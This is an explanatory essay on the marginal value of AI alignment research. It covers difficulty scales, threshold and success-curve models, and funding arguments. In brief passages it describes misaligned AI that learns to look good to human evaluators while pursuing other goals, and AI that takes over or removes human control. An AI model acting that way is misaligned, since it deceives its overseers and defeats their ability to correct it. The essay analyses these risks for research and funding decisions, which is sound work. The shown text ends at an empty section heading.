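# Why extra work on AI alignment is worth most when the problem is neither easy nor hopeless

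## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The last condition is the hard part. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses chess to explain why in its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. People checking a system more competent than any human expert would be in the novice's position, and if its goals conflicted with theirs, the consequences could be dire. The worst outcome, known in the field as doom, is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by misaligned AI. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to that outcome.

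Many people who do or fund alignment work think that an extra unit of it does the most good if alignment is moderately difficult. If the problem is easy, developers will solve it anyway, and if it is hopeless, nobody will solve it even with the extra work.

Difficulty here means the total effort needed to solve alignment before anyone builds AI that could take over. The claim implies that someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may have as weak a case for funding alignment research as someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible.

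### Expected value, marginal value and survival

"The most good" refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The expected value of alignment work is the amount it raises the chance of avoiding doom, multiplied by the value of avoiding it. Suppose a grant raises that chance from 60% to 60.01%, and doom would kill all eight billion people alive. The grant saves 800,000 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

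Anyone deciding whether to add work needs to know its marginal value, which is the expected good one more unit would do given all the effort already expected. Marginal value is easily confused with average value. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated one researcher's impact by taking a 10% chance that the whole research community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen, and dividing it by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, so the next person to join adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort cuts the risk by the same percentage. On that assumption, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 achieves no more than going from 500 to 1,000 did, and takes twice as many new people.

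Another commenter doubted that anyone could determine how talent relates to results, and thought returns might even increase over some ranges, because one brilliant researcher might fail alone where a whole organisation would succeed. The dispute matters because the claim about middling difficulty depends on the shape of the success curve, which plots the probability of solving the problem against total effort.

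The other number in the product, the value of avoiding doom, is vast for longtermists, who give great weight to the far future because far more people may live then than live now. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and a permanent loss of control would let systems that do not share human aims determine how good those lives are. Riley Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that some people conclude that making such a catastrophe a little less likely would be by far the best use of scarce resources, much better than tackling poverty or improving global health. Thorstad argues against this conclusion. If avoiding doom is worth the same amount whichever project achieves it, longtermists who accept the conclusion can leave that amount out and rank projects by how much each one raises the chance of survival with the same resources.

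Because the stakes are so large, extra work may do the most good when the problem is moderately hard and still be worth funding when it is easier or harder. The career post found that safety work looked poor only to someone with a rather specific set of confident beliefs: that the field will have plenty of staff, that their work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway.

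### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic published the clearest statement of the claim in March 2023. The company wrote that building safe advanced AI could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios.

In the optimistic scenarios, safety failures pose very little risk of catastrophe because techniques that already existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. Anthropic named two, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, following written principles. The main remaining dangers would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's alignment research would then matter much less, though it would speed up useful applications, and the company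 might turn towards helping policymakers with the structural risks.

In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others. In the cases it called "medium-easy", developers could make a lot of progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. In the "medium-hard" cases, the most promising approach seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that a person can understand.

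In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control or dictate values to a system broadly more capable than they are. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques do not work and to raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the effort might go into safety research while AI progress is halted. The company added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

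Anthropic therefore took what it called a portfolio approach. It wanted research that would improve outcomes in intermediate scenarios, where safety research is "most likely to have an outsized impact", and still raise the alarm in pessimistic ones, where research is "unlikely to move the needle much on AI risk". It wrote that there is less need for technical safety research in optimistic scenarios.

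That is the claim almost word for word, but Anthropic did not argue for it at length, and part of it is true by definition, because the company defined an intermediate scenario as one in which enough focused work succeeds. The definition doesn't settle how wide the intermediate range is, or whether the next researcher makes a difference within it or only the first few thousand do. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer. It builds frontier AI, which it can keep doing in an intermediate scenario but, by its own account, would have to stop doing in a pessimistic one.

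In late July 2026 the statement still carried its original date, 8 March 2023, and no note of revision. Its description of which techniques are "already" available therefore applies to 2023.

### A scale of difficulty

Later in 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, turned the three scenarios into a graph. Its horizontal axis shows difficulty, from "trivial" to "impossible", with three examples in between. The easiest is the steam engine, which inventors got working largely by trial and error, before anyone had a good theory of heat. The next is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon through an enormous and expensive engineering effort. The hardest is P versus NP, the open question in theoretical computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Each curve shows how one group of people spreads its probability over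 these difficulties.

The landmarks differ in the kind of difficulty they posed as well as the amount. Apollo succeeded through money and organisation, while clever people have worked on P versus NP for decades without settling it, and it is far from obvious that twice as many mathematicians would have done so. A funder would want to know which sort of hard problem alignment is. Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a long attempt to place alignment on Olah's scale, begins by working out how hard each landmark was.

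Olah's graph also gives "middling" a more exact meaning. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) reports the argument that safety research improves the odds by dealing with progressively harder scenarios, and that the best work to promote develops methods that nobody otherwise would and that would reduce the risk in some scenarios. On this account, the range of difficulty where extra work is most valuable starts just beyond the scenarios that expected work would handle. That point may be far from the middle of the scale, and it moves as the field advances.

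Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, still held a view close to the curve that Olah had labelled "Anthropic" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues. If alignment requires only training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, Hubinger writes, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end and developers can handle it. But Hubinger thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible and sees little evidence against it, because people could still check what the models of 2025 were doing by reading the transcripts. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, makes a similar point in Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), describing the work up to then as alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. These are the opinions of two employees, not a revised company position,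 but they suggest that three years of progress had not convinced everyone in the debate that alignment is easy.

Martin replaced the landmarks with techniques. For each of the ten levels, Martin names the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI if alignment were that hard. Martin divides the scale after levels 3 and 7, which makes four bands when "impossible" is counted separately.

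| Levels | What goes wrong | What would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Little, or errors that show in the system's behaviour | Ordinary training, with careful feedback from people or from AI standing in for them (RLHF, Constitutional AI) |
| 4–7 | Systems learn to look good to human evaluators while pursuing something else | Oversight with AI assistance, including AI research into better oversight; from level 6, tools that inspect a system's internal workings; at level 7, experiments on dangerous but contained systems |
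| 8–9 | Systems gain abilities so suddenly that earlier methods fail, and nobody can safely experiment on them | A theory, ready in advance, of how AI systems generalise from training; at level 9, a replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle | Nothing |

In 2023 Martin placed the methods developers were using between levels 2 and 3, with much research under way on levels 4 to 6. The scale only ranks the levels by difficulty, and Martin suspected big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. Level 5 is therefore not half as hard as level 10, and a funder cannot use the scale to calculate how much effort a level requires.

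The difficulty of alignment also depends on what counts as success. A technique might have to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or it might only have to align a system capable enough to reduce the remaining risk, for instance by doing alignment research. The lower standard could turn a level 8 problem into a level 5 one.

Martin points out that a technique too weak to solve alignment can still make a system *look* aligned, and make it more useful and marketable. Anthropic's three scenarios leave this out. If alignment is hard, extra work on easy techniques may do harm by speeding up AI development while hiding the problem. At the hard end of the scale, the value of such work could therefore be negative, rather than close to zero as the simple version of the claim implies.

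### Worlds, beliefs and budgets

People use the claim to make three different points, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

On one reading, the claim is about how hard alignment actually is, regardless of what anyone believes. Extra work achieves most in worlds where the effort required is close to the effort that people will make anyway. Anthropic's sentence about outsized impact is a claim of this sort.

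The claim about beliefs is that extra work has the highest expected value for a person whose p(doom) is neither very low nor very high. This does not follow from the claim about worlds, because two funders who both put p(doom) at 50% can have good reason to reach opposite conclusions about extra work. One might believe that alignment is either trivial or impossible, with no idea which. Extra work is then worthless, since it changes nothing in either case. The other might believe that the field will come very close to solving the problem and could just as easily miss as succeed, in which case a little more work could be worth a great deal. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the related point that a decision should depend on the chance that a particular action averts doom, which can be minute even when doom is likely.

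On the budget reading, funders should put the most money into alignment when the problem is moderately difficult. This reading depends on facts that the other two do not, such as what other funders are already paying for and what else the money could buy. If alignment is moderately difficult but there are plenty of grants and too few people able to use them, another million dollars might achieve very little. Funders also need not give up on AI risk if alignment is easy or hopeless. Martin notes that the misuse of well-aligned AI becomes a relatively bigger problem as alignment gets easier, so if alignment is easy, money should move towards work on misuse and geopolitics. If it is hopeless, on Anthropic's account, money should go into showing that alignment has failed and that development must stop.

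A funder also has to choose without knowing which scenario is real, and some research is useful in several. Anthropic gives the example of better ways to tell how safe a system is. In an optimistic scenario they would show that the systems are safe, in an intermediate one they would help keep the risk low, and in a pessimistic one they would provide the evidence needed to persuade everyone else to stop.

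## How a threshold problem puts the highest value in the middle

On some problems, progress adds value steadily. When we reduce extreme poverty by giving people cash, the next 1% of progress helps about as much as the previous 1%. A threshold problem, by contrast, yields almost all its value when someone fully solves it. Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem: 99 steps of a 100-step proof are worth far less than all 100 if nobody finds the last one.

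If alignment is a threshold problem, a short mathematical argument implies that extra work does the most good when the problem is moderately difficult. The range that counts as moderate, and how much less extra work achieves at the extremes, depend on the probabilities people assign to different levels of difficulty, which they cannot measure.

### An unknown threshold

Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the model while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) deals with one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well.

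Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, and that people achieve nothing until their total effort reaches D, at which point they solve the problem completely. For alignment, let E be the total effort, in researcher-years, that the world will make before anyone builds AI that could take over. The world solves alignment in time if E is at least D.

If everyone knew D, the success curve would be a step, from no chance of success just below D to certainty at D. Extra work would be worth everything if it carried the total over the step, and nothing otherwise. Since nobody knows D, each person has to spread their probability over the values it might take. Their chance of success, p, is the probability that D is no larger than E. One more researcher-year changes the outcome only if D lies in the narrow gap between E and E + 1, so

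marginal value = V × f(E)

where V is the value of solving the problem and f(E) is the probability density of D at E, meaning the probability per researcher-year that the threshold lies just there. Suppose a funder expects 10,000 researcher-years of work and sees a 0.01% chance that alignment needs more than 10,000 but no more than 10,001. Paying for one more then raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points.

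This formula already implies much of the claim. If alignment is easy, D is probably far below E, and if it is hopeless, D is far above E or does not exist. Either way, D is unlikely to fall in the range that one more researcher-year would cover. To work out how quickly the value falls on each side, and whether it falls equally fast on both, we also have to assume a shape for D's distribution. Most of the worked figures below are illustrative arithmetic without a published source, and none of them is an estimate of how hard alignment is.

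### When effort multiplies the odds

One convenient assumption uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 99% chance is odds of 99. Suppose that

odds of success = (E/m)^k

Here m is the median difficulty, the amount of effort that gives an even chance of success, and k is the steepness of the curve. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds by 2^k, so if k is 1, twice the effort gives twice the odds. Going from a 10% chance of success to a 90% chance then takes 81 times as much effort. If k is 4, it takes only three times as much. A higher k therefore means less uncertainty about how hard the problem is.

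The slope of this curve is the chance of success that one more unit of effort adds:

slope = k·p(1−p)/E

Across worlds where people make the same effort but the median difficulty of alignment differs, E and k stay the same, so the slope varies only with p(1−p). That product is zero when success is impossible or certain, and it is largest, at one quarter, when p is 50%.

Suppose extra work doubles the odds of success, meaning the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. This raises a 1% chance of success to about 2%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 99% chance to 99.5%. The gain is small at 1% because twice a very small chance is still small, and at 99% because only one percentage point is left to gain.

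But the peak is broad. At a 30% or 70% chance of success, the slope is 84% of its maximum, and at 10% or 90% it is still 36%. It falls to 4% only at 1% or 99%. On these assumptions, someone who thinks alignment has a 90% chance of failing should value extra work as much as someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of succeeding, and more than a third as much as someone who thinks the odds are even.

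Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, presented the extreme case in a dialogue called *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). An investor, Amber, asks a security expert, Coral, to help a company that has raised $100 million for drones that will trade goods in countries with poor markets. The head of the company has no plan for security and dismisses the worry that someone might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber argues that the stakes are so high that even raising the chance of security from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

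Coral objects that nobody can assume hard work will add ten percentage points to the chance of success. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000:1, some very tactful advice might quintuple the chance, but the odds would still be 200,000:1, and both chances round to 0.0%. Coral adds that if the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways of raising that to 30% or 80%.

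Multiplying the odds by five would take a project from a 15% chance of success to 47%. That gain of 32 percentage points is about 80,000 times the drone company's gain. But this comparison assumes that the same advice would multiply the odds by five in both companies. The advice might do more where the managers listen, or where they have neglected security so badly that the first few fixes are easy. Coral also thinks that secure drones remain possible if somebody else runs the project, so the problem can be solvable even if this company has no hope of solving it.

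*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a closely related formula to study humanity's chances of a very good future. In its "hidden-difficulty model", each unit of effort raises the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount, α. The probability of success, p, then rises at a rate of α·p(1−p), which is again largest when p is 50%. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within a single problem. A unit of work on a problem with a 2% chance of success does as much good as one on a problem with a 50% chance if it raises the log-odds about thirteen times as much. Extra work is therefore worth most in the middle only if the same work has a similar effect on the log-odds everywhere.

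### A harder problem or a smaller field

The comparison so far has been between worlds with the same effort but different difficulties. It does not always follow mathematically that, as effort grows within one world, a field's early work achieves little, work becomes most valuable when success could go either way, and it loses value again as success becomes likely.

The difference comes from the E at the bottom of the slope formula. When the field grows, p changes and so does E, and each extra researcher becomes a smaller share of the total. If k is greater than 1, the value of one more unit first rises and then falls, with its peak where

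p = (k−1)/2k

The peak comes at a 25% chance of success when k is 2, at 37.5% when k is 4, and at 45% when k is 10. It never reaches 50%. If k is 1 or less, there is no peak, and each unit of work is worth less than the one before.

Suppose that k is 1 and the median difficulty is 10,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is 1% with 100 researcher-years of expected work and 50% with 10,000. Yet one more researcher-year raises the chance of success almost four times as much in the smaller field, because it is a much larger share of the total work there, which more than makes up for the lower chance of success.

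Cotton-Barratt offers a test of deep uncertainty that can help in choosing k. By this test, a person does not know even the order of magnitude of a difficulty D if they put at most 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X, whatever X is. In the odds formula, this requires a k of about 0.54 or less. A k of 1 fails the test because it puts 52% of the probability inside one tenfold range. Anyone that uncertain about alignment should think its first researchers did more expected good per person than the next ones will. They can still believe that extra work is worth most in worlds where p is 50%, because that peak comes from comparing different difficulties at the same effort and exists for every k.

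The distinction matters when people argue that a field deserves more money because its prospects have improved. If extra effort alone has raised the chance of success from 5% to 50%, the next unit of effort is worth more than before only if k is above roughly 1.8. If the prospects improved because researchers learned that the problem was easier than they had feared, the comparison is between two levels of difficulty, and the case for more money is much stronger.

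The two peaks coincide in Forethought's version because the thousandth researcher multiplies the odds by as much as the first. That assumption is generous, since people usually do the easiest research first. A funder who considers percentage increases in the field's size will also find the peak at 50%, because a 1% increase adds an amount proportional to k·p(1−p). For the same reason, a success curve plotted against the logarithm of effort can look steepest in the middle even if one more researcher would add more at the left-hand end.

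### Other success curves

The symmetrical peak at 50% comes from the odds formula. Suppose instead that every unit of effort has the same small chance, λ, of solving the problem, whatever people have tried before. The chance of success after E units, p, is then 1 − e^(−λE). The slope is λ(1−p), the chance that the new unit finds a solution multiplied by the chance that nobody else has.

A harder problem has a smaller λ. At a fixed level of effort, the slope is greatest when λE equals 1, where the chance of success is 63%. It falls to 63% of its maximum when the chance of success is 90%, and to 26% when the chance is 10%, so extra work is worth more on a fairly easy problem than on a fairly hard one. If the difficulty stays the same and the field grows, there is again no peak, because each new unit of effort is more likely than the last to duplicate a success that would have happened anyway.

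Real research is unlikely to succeed at a constant rate, and *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) examines one reason. In its economic model, an agent pays to think up approaches without knowing which are valid. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. A long run of failure could therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the agent knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile.

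On Wu's assumptions, failure suggests that both the approach and the problem are worse than they seemed, so an approach's expected rate of success drops as effort on it accumulates without success. The value of extra work can also differ a good deal at the same p(doom), depending on whether a grant funds a new approach or a longer attempt at an old one.

Cotton-Barratt's own assumption removes the peak altogether. A very uncertain person might find every doubling of effort equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it looks like a flat box on a graph of difficulty with a logarithmic scale. After z units of effort,

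chance of success = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x)

and one more unit adds

1/(z·ln(y/x))

as long as z lies between x and y. Below x or above y, it adds nothing.

Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of effort within that range raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. At 10,000 researcher-years the chance is one third, and one more researcher-year adds about 0.0014 percentage points. At 100,000, one more adds a tenth as much.

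If expected effort stays at 10,000 researcher-years and the possible difficulties run from 5,000 to 5 million, the chance of success is 10%. If they run from 20 to 20,000, it is 90%. One more researcher-year adds the same 0.0014 percentage points in both cases, because both ranges are a thousandfold wide. It adds that amount wherever the expected effort falls within the range, but adds nothing if the effort falls outside it, as it would if the lowest plausible difficulty were 20,000 or the highest were 5,000.

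The table compares the three curves at a fixed level of effort. The last three columns give the value of one more unit as a percentage of its curve's highest value.

| Expected chance of success | Chance if the odds double | Odds formula | Constant rate | Log-uniform range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 26% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 95% | 36% | 63% | 100% |
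| 99% | 99.5% | 4% | 13% | 100% |

On all three curves, extra work is worthless when success is impossible or certain. The curves differ on whether extra work is worth much less at a 10% chance of success than at a 50% chance, and most of the practical argument is about cases like that.

Cotton-Barratt uses the box, with its flat top and vertical sides, as a rough approximation of beliefs that really form a smooth hump. In the middle of the range, it should rarely be wrong by much more than a factor of two. It becomes misleading when people know something definite about the problem. If part of the work is routine and will certainly take 1,000 units, the plausible difficulties may cluster just above 1,000. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the probability spikes at that point. A funder who knew of such a method for alignment, and expected the field to stop just short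 of completing it, would have an unusually strong case for paying for the rest.

Failure so far also changes the next unit's chance of success. If 10,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, and people would have recognised one, they can rule out every difficulty below 10,000. The remaining probability is spread over a narrower range, so the next unit's chance of success rises from 1/(z·ln(y/x)) to 1/(z·ln(y/z)), a 50% increase in the example with a range from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties and no upper limit. The next unit's chance is then α/z, where α here describes the thickness of the tail. The value is inversely proportional to the work already done, as it is with the log-uniform range, but a Pareto distribution implies that the problem is certainly solvable. For problems that may be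 impossible, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value by the probability that a solution exists.

### What uncertainty does to the peak

Moorhouse's post warns against the argument, sometimes made for joining a big push on alignment, that the world is not quite on track and one more focused effort would get it there. This argument treats a best guess about how hard alignment is as if it were certain, which makes the push look decisive.

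Suppose the expected effort is 10,000 researcher-years, a proposed push would double it, and the best guess at the difficulty is 15,000. If the guess is right, the push turns certain failure into certain success. But suppose the true figure could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range around the guess, with every doubling equally likely. The push then adds ten percentage points. Moorhouse gives the general formula: raising total effort from z0 to z1 adds

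ln(z1/z0)/ln(y/x)

to the chance of success. The top of the fraction is the size of the push, and the bottom is the width of the uncertainty. A doubling adds 30 points if the plausible range is tenfold, ten points if it is a thousandfold, and five if it is a millionfold. Moorhouse recommends what the post calls "moderate fatalism", the attitude that one's own work will very probably not make the difference but that the small chance can still fully justify it.

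Cotton-Barratt replied, and Moorhouse agreed, that a point estimate can make extra work look either more or less valuable than it is. If the best guess in the example were 50,000 researcher-years, doubling the effort from 10,000 to 20,000 would seem useless. With a thousandfold range around that guess, the doubling adds the same ten percentage points to the chance of success, because the problem may be easier than the best guess suggests.

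In the odds formula, uncertainty makes extra work worth less when the median difficulty is close to the expected effort and more when it is far away. A fairly confident person might have a k of 2, and a very uncertain one a k of 0.5. If both think the median difficulty equals the expected effort, the uncertain person will think an extra unit of effort adds a quarter as much to the chance of success as the confident person does. If both think the median is a hundred times the expected effort, the uncertain person will think it adds about 200 times as much. So the less sure people are of how hard alignment is, the less it matters whether their best guess falls in the middle.

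Nobody knows how much work the rest of the world will do, either. Moorhouse notes that the simple model leaves out this uncertainty, as well as any value in a partial solution. In the model, success depends only on whether effort (E) exceeds difficulty (D), so uncertainty about E tends to make the peak less sharp, as uncertainty about D does.

### Solving the problem sooner

Cotton-Barratt had another objection to assuming that a problem is either solved or never solved. *Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, an overview of the series, notes that researchers will probably solve most solvable problems eventually. Extra work mainly makes the solution arrive earlier.

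For many problems, all the benefit comes from solving them. Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) takes fusion power as an example. It supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working reactor would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. An extra dollar now would then be worth about $22, because people could expect to have fusion a little sooner. The inputs are rough guesses, used to show how the formula works.

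Alignment has a deadline, because a solution is useless once a misaligned system has taken over. Moorhouse therefore takes "solving" a problem to mean solving it by a certain date or before some other event. Finding a solution sooner still matters, because it may then arrive before the deadline instead of after it.

It also makes the value of extra work smoother than a single step would suggest. Suppose everyone knew that alignment would take exactly 10,000 researcher-years, and 1,000 researchers were working on it, so they would solve it in ten years. Nobody knows when AI capable of taking over will arrive, but there is a 5% chance that it comes in the tenth year. An extra 100 researcher-years would bring the solution forward by a tenth of a year and raise the chance of having it in time by half a percentage point. The extra work therefore has a modest, predictable value even though the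 difficulty is known exactly. It would be worth most if dangerous AI were likely to arrive at about the same time as the solution, and very little if one were sure to come decades before the other.

When the deadline is uncertain, total effort also differs between scenarios. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for a world in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with safety work for a world in which it takes 20 to 70 years. If every doubling of effort is equally likely to solve the problem, an extra unit's chance of solving it is proportional to 1/x, where x is now all the work that people will do before they need the solution. People will have done less work by an early deadline, so each extra unit is more likely to solve the problem.

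Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. The median respondent thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late scenario would attract ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable, despite its lower probability. In another version of the model, where work now attracts more work later, extra work on the late scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Each quantity had only five to eight estimates, which varied widely and reflect 2015 expectations about AI.

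The formula is still useful even though those inputs are out of date, and it qualifies the claim that extra work is worth most in the middle. Comparing easy, moderate and hard worlds at a fixed level of effort ignores the possibility that some of them will see much more work than others. If people work harder when danger is visible, a hard world where the danger is obvious may have a larger E, and less need of one more researcher, than a moderate world where everything seems to be going well.

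### Many problems instead of one

The argument so far treats alignment as a single problem with a single threshold, but it may be closer to a field of many separate problems, each worth something to solve. Cotton-Barratt argues that such fields also tend to have logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort yields about the same benefit. In a field, this pattern describes the benefit actually achieved, not just the benefit people should expect in advance, as with a single problem.

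The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems requiring 10 to 100 units of effort as 100 to 1,000. Second, the benefit of solving a problem is unrelated to its difficulty. If both hold, researchers who start with the easiest problems will need about ten times as much effort for each new group as for the previous one, and will get about the same total benefit from it.

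Cotton-Barratt checks how closely returns follow a logarithmic pattern when researchers have no idea which problems are easy. In one example, researchers face 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved. They have solved 16 after 200 units of effort and 58 after 1,000. If returns were logarithmic, an extra unit at 1,000 would achieve a fifth of what it achieved at 200, but in the example it achieves about a quarter.

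In a field like this, early work is the most valuable per unit, and its value doesn't depend on whether the total effort reaches a threshold. But the argument doesn't cover cases where one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and alignment may be such a case. If a system able to take over has to be safe in every important respect, then solving 90 problems out of 100 may not save anyone. The total effort needed could depend almost entirely on the hardest of them. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about single problems, where one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty and progress on the rest may help very little.

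### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who compare causes usually do without success curves. Many in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good, multiply three factors:

- importance, the good done for each percentage of the problem solved
- tractability, the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in effort
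- neglectedness, the percentage increase in effort that one more unit represents

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done by one more unit of effort. Moorhouse points out that the formula is true by definition but uninformative until someone adds an assumption about how the factors behave. Cotton-Barratt derived almost the same product from the threshold model. In that version, importance is the size of the benefit, neglectedness is the reciprocal of past investment, and tractability is the remaining factor.

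Importance and tractability are awkward to apply to a threshold problem. Depending on how one measures progress, either progress has no importance until the last step or the problem has no tractability until then. Forethought avoids this by treating the remaining chance of failure, 1−p, as the problem to solve. Tractability is then the share of that chance that a given percentage increase in effort removes.

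Applying this definition to the odds formula gives another explanation of the peak. Importance is V(1−p), tractability is k·p and neglectedness is 1/E. When success is 99% likely, the problem is highly tractable, but only one percentage point of failure is left to remove. When success is 1% likely, nearly all the value is still at stake, but tractability is close to zero. Importance times tractability is the same in both cases and about 25 times larger at 50%. Averaging each factor over different scenarios and then multiplying the averages misses this, because tractability is high in the scenarios where importance is low.

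Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that tractability varies much less than people suppose. Kwa measures it as the fraction of a problem that doubling the effort would be expected to solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. Doubling the effort would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than that, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable needs ten more doublings, about a thousand times the effort, for a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks that most problems people can solve in theory are at least that tractable. With a thousand times the resources, for instance, humanity would have far better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars.

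Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar conclusion from the log-uniform range, where tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work might be needed. Raising the upper limit from ten times the work already done to a million times reduces tractability only sixfold.

If these arguments apply to alignment, difficulty matters less than the claim about the middle implies. Kwa mentions that many alignment researchers put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 30%, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance from nuclear war over the next century at roughly 0.1%. That is a 300-fold difference in importance. Even if alignment were ten times less tractable than the baseline and preventing nuclear war were at the baseline, work on alignment would still be 30 times as valuable before any adjustment for neglectedness.

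The drone company falls far outside this range. If success has a one-in-a-million chance and doubling the effort doubles the odds, the doubling adds one in a million, which is 100,000 times less than Kwa's baseline. Kwa's argument allows for such cases only when a solution is impossible in theory, nobody has a plan of attack, or the next doubling is unusually unproductive. One commenter illustrated the last condition with the COVID vaccine. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to produce a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

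Commenters also disagreed about whether alignment meets the conditions. One estimated that 20 researchers had already put in about 100,000 hours over five years without agreeing on a solution. Another quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, as saying that the institute saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. If the institute is right, alignment would be one of Kwa's exceptions. A further objection was that tractability depends on where one draws a problem's boundaries. A researcher working on the part of alignment that will be finished tomorrow is also working on alignment as a whole, and the two problems can differ greatly in tractability.

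The commenters discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours failing to solve a mathematics problem. One thought the student should still expect more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since some trick might work, and that only strong evidence could justify a much lower figure. Another replied that a student who could not learn anything new would already have tried every tool they had, so less than 1% was reasonable. The first commenter thought an academic field working on alignment was less likely to get stuck, because it can learn as it goes. Anyone who calls alignment hopeless is claiming to know that the field will get stuck anyway, and needs evidence about the problem itself to put the value of another doubling far below Kwa's range.

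## Why p(doom) alone does not settle the value of extra work

Critics of AI safety sometimes call it a "Pascal's mugging". Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Pascal's Mugging* for cases where a stranger promises something so enormous that a simple expected-value calculation favours paying, although the promise is almost certainly false. The critics think advocates act like this stranger when they ask for money and careers because the whole human future is at stake. Advocates often reply that p(doom) is much too high for the comparison to work.

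*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this reply at length. Its author asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, while the author's own figure was about 1%. The post argues that people reason about probabilities like these every day. For example, someone who knows that a library gives away free ice cream one day a week, but has forgotten which day, can drop in to check without making a Pascal's wager.

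In an April 2026 post, Thornley argues that the advocates are citing the wrong probability and that the critics are underestimating the one that matters.

### The coin and the stranger

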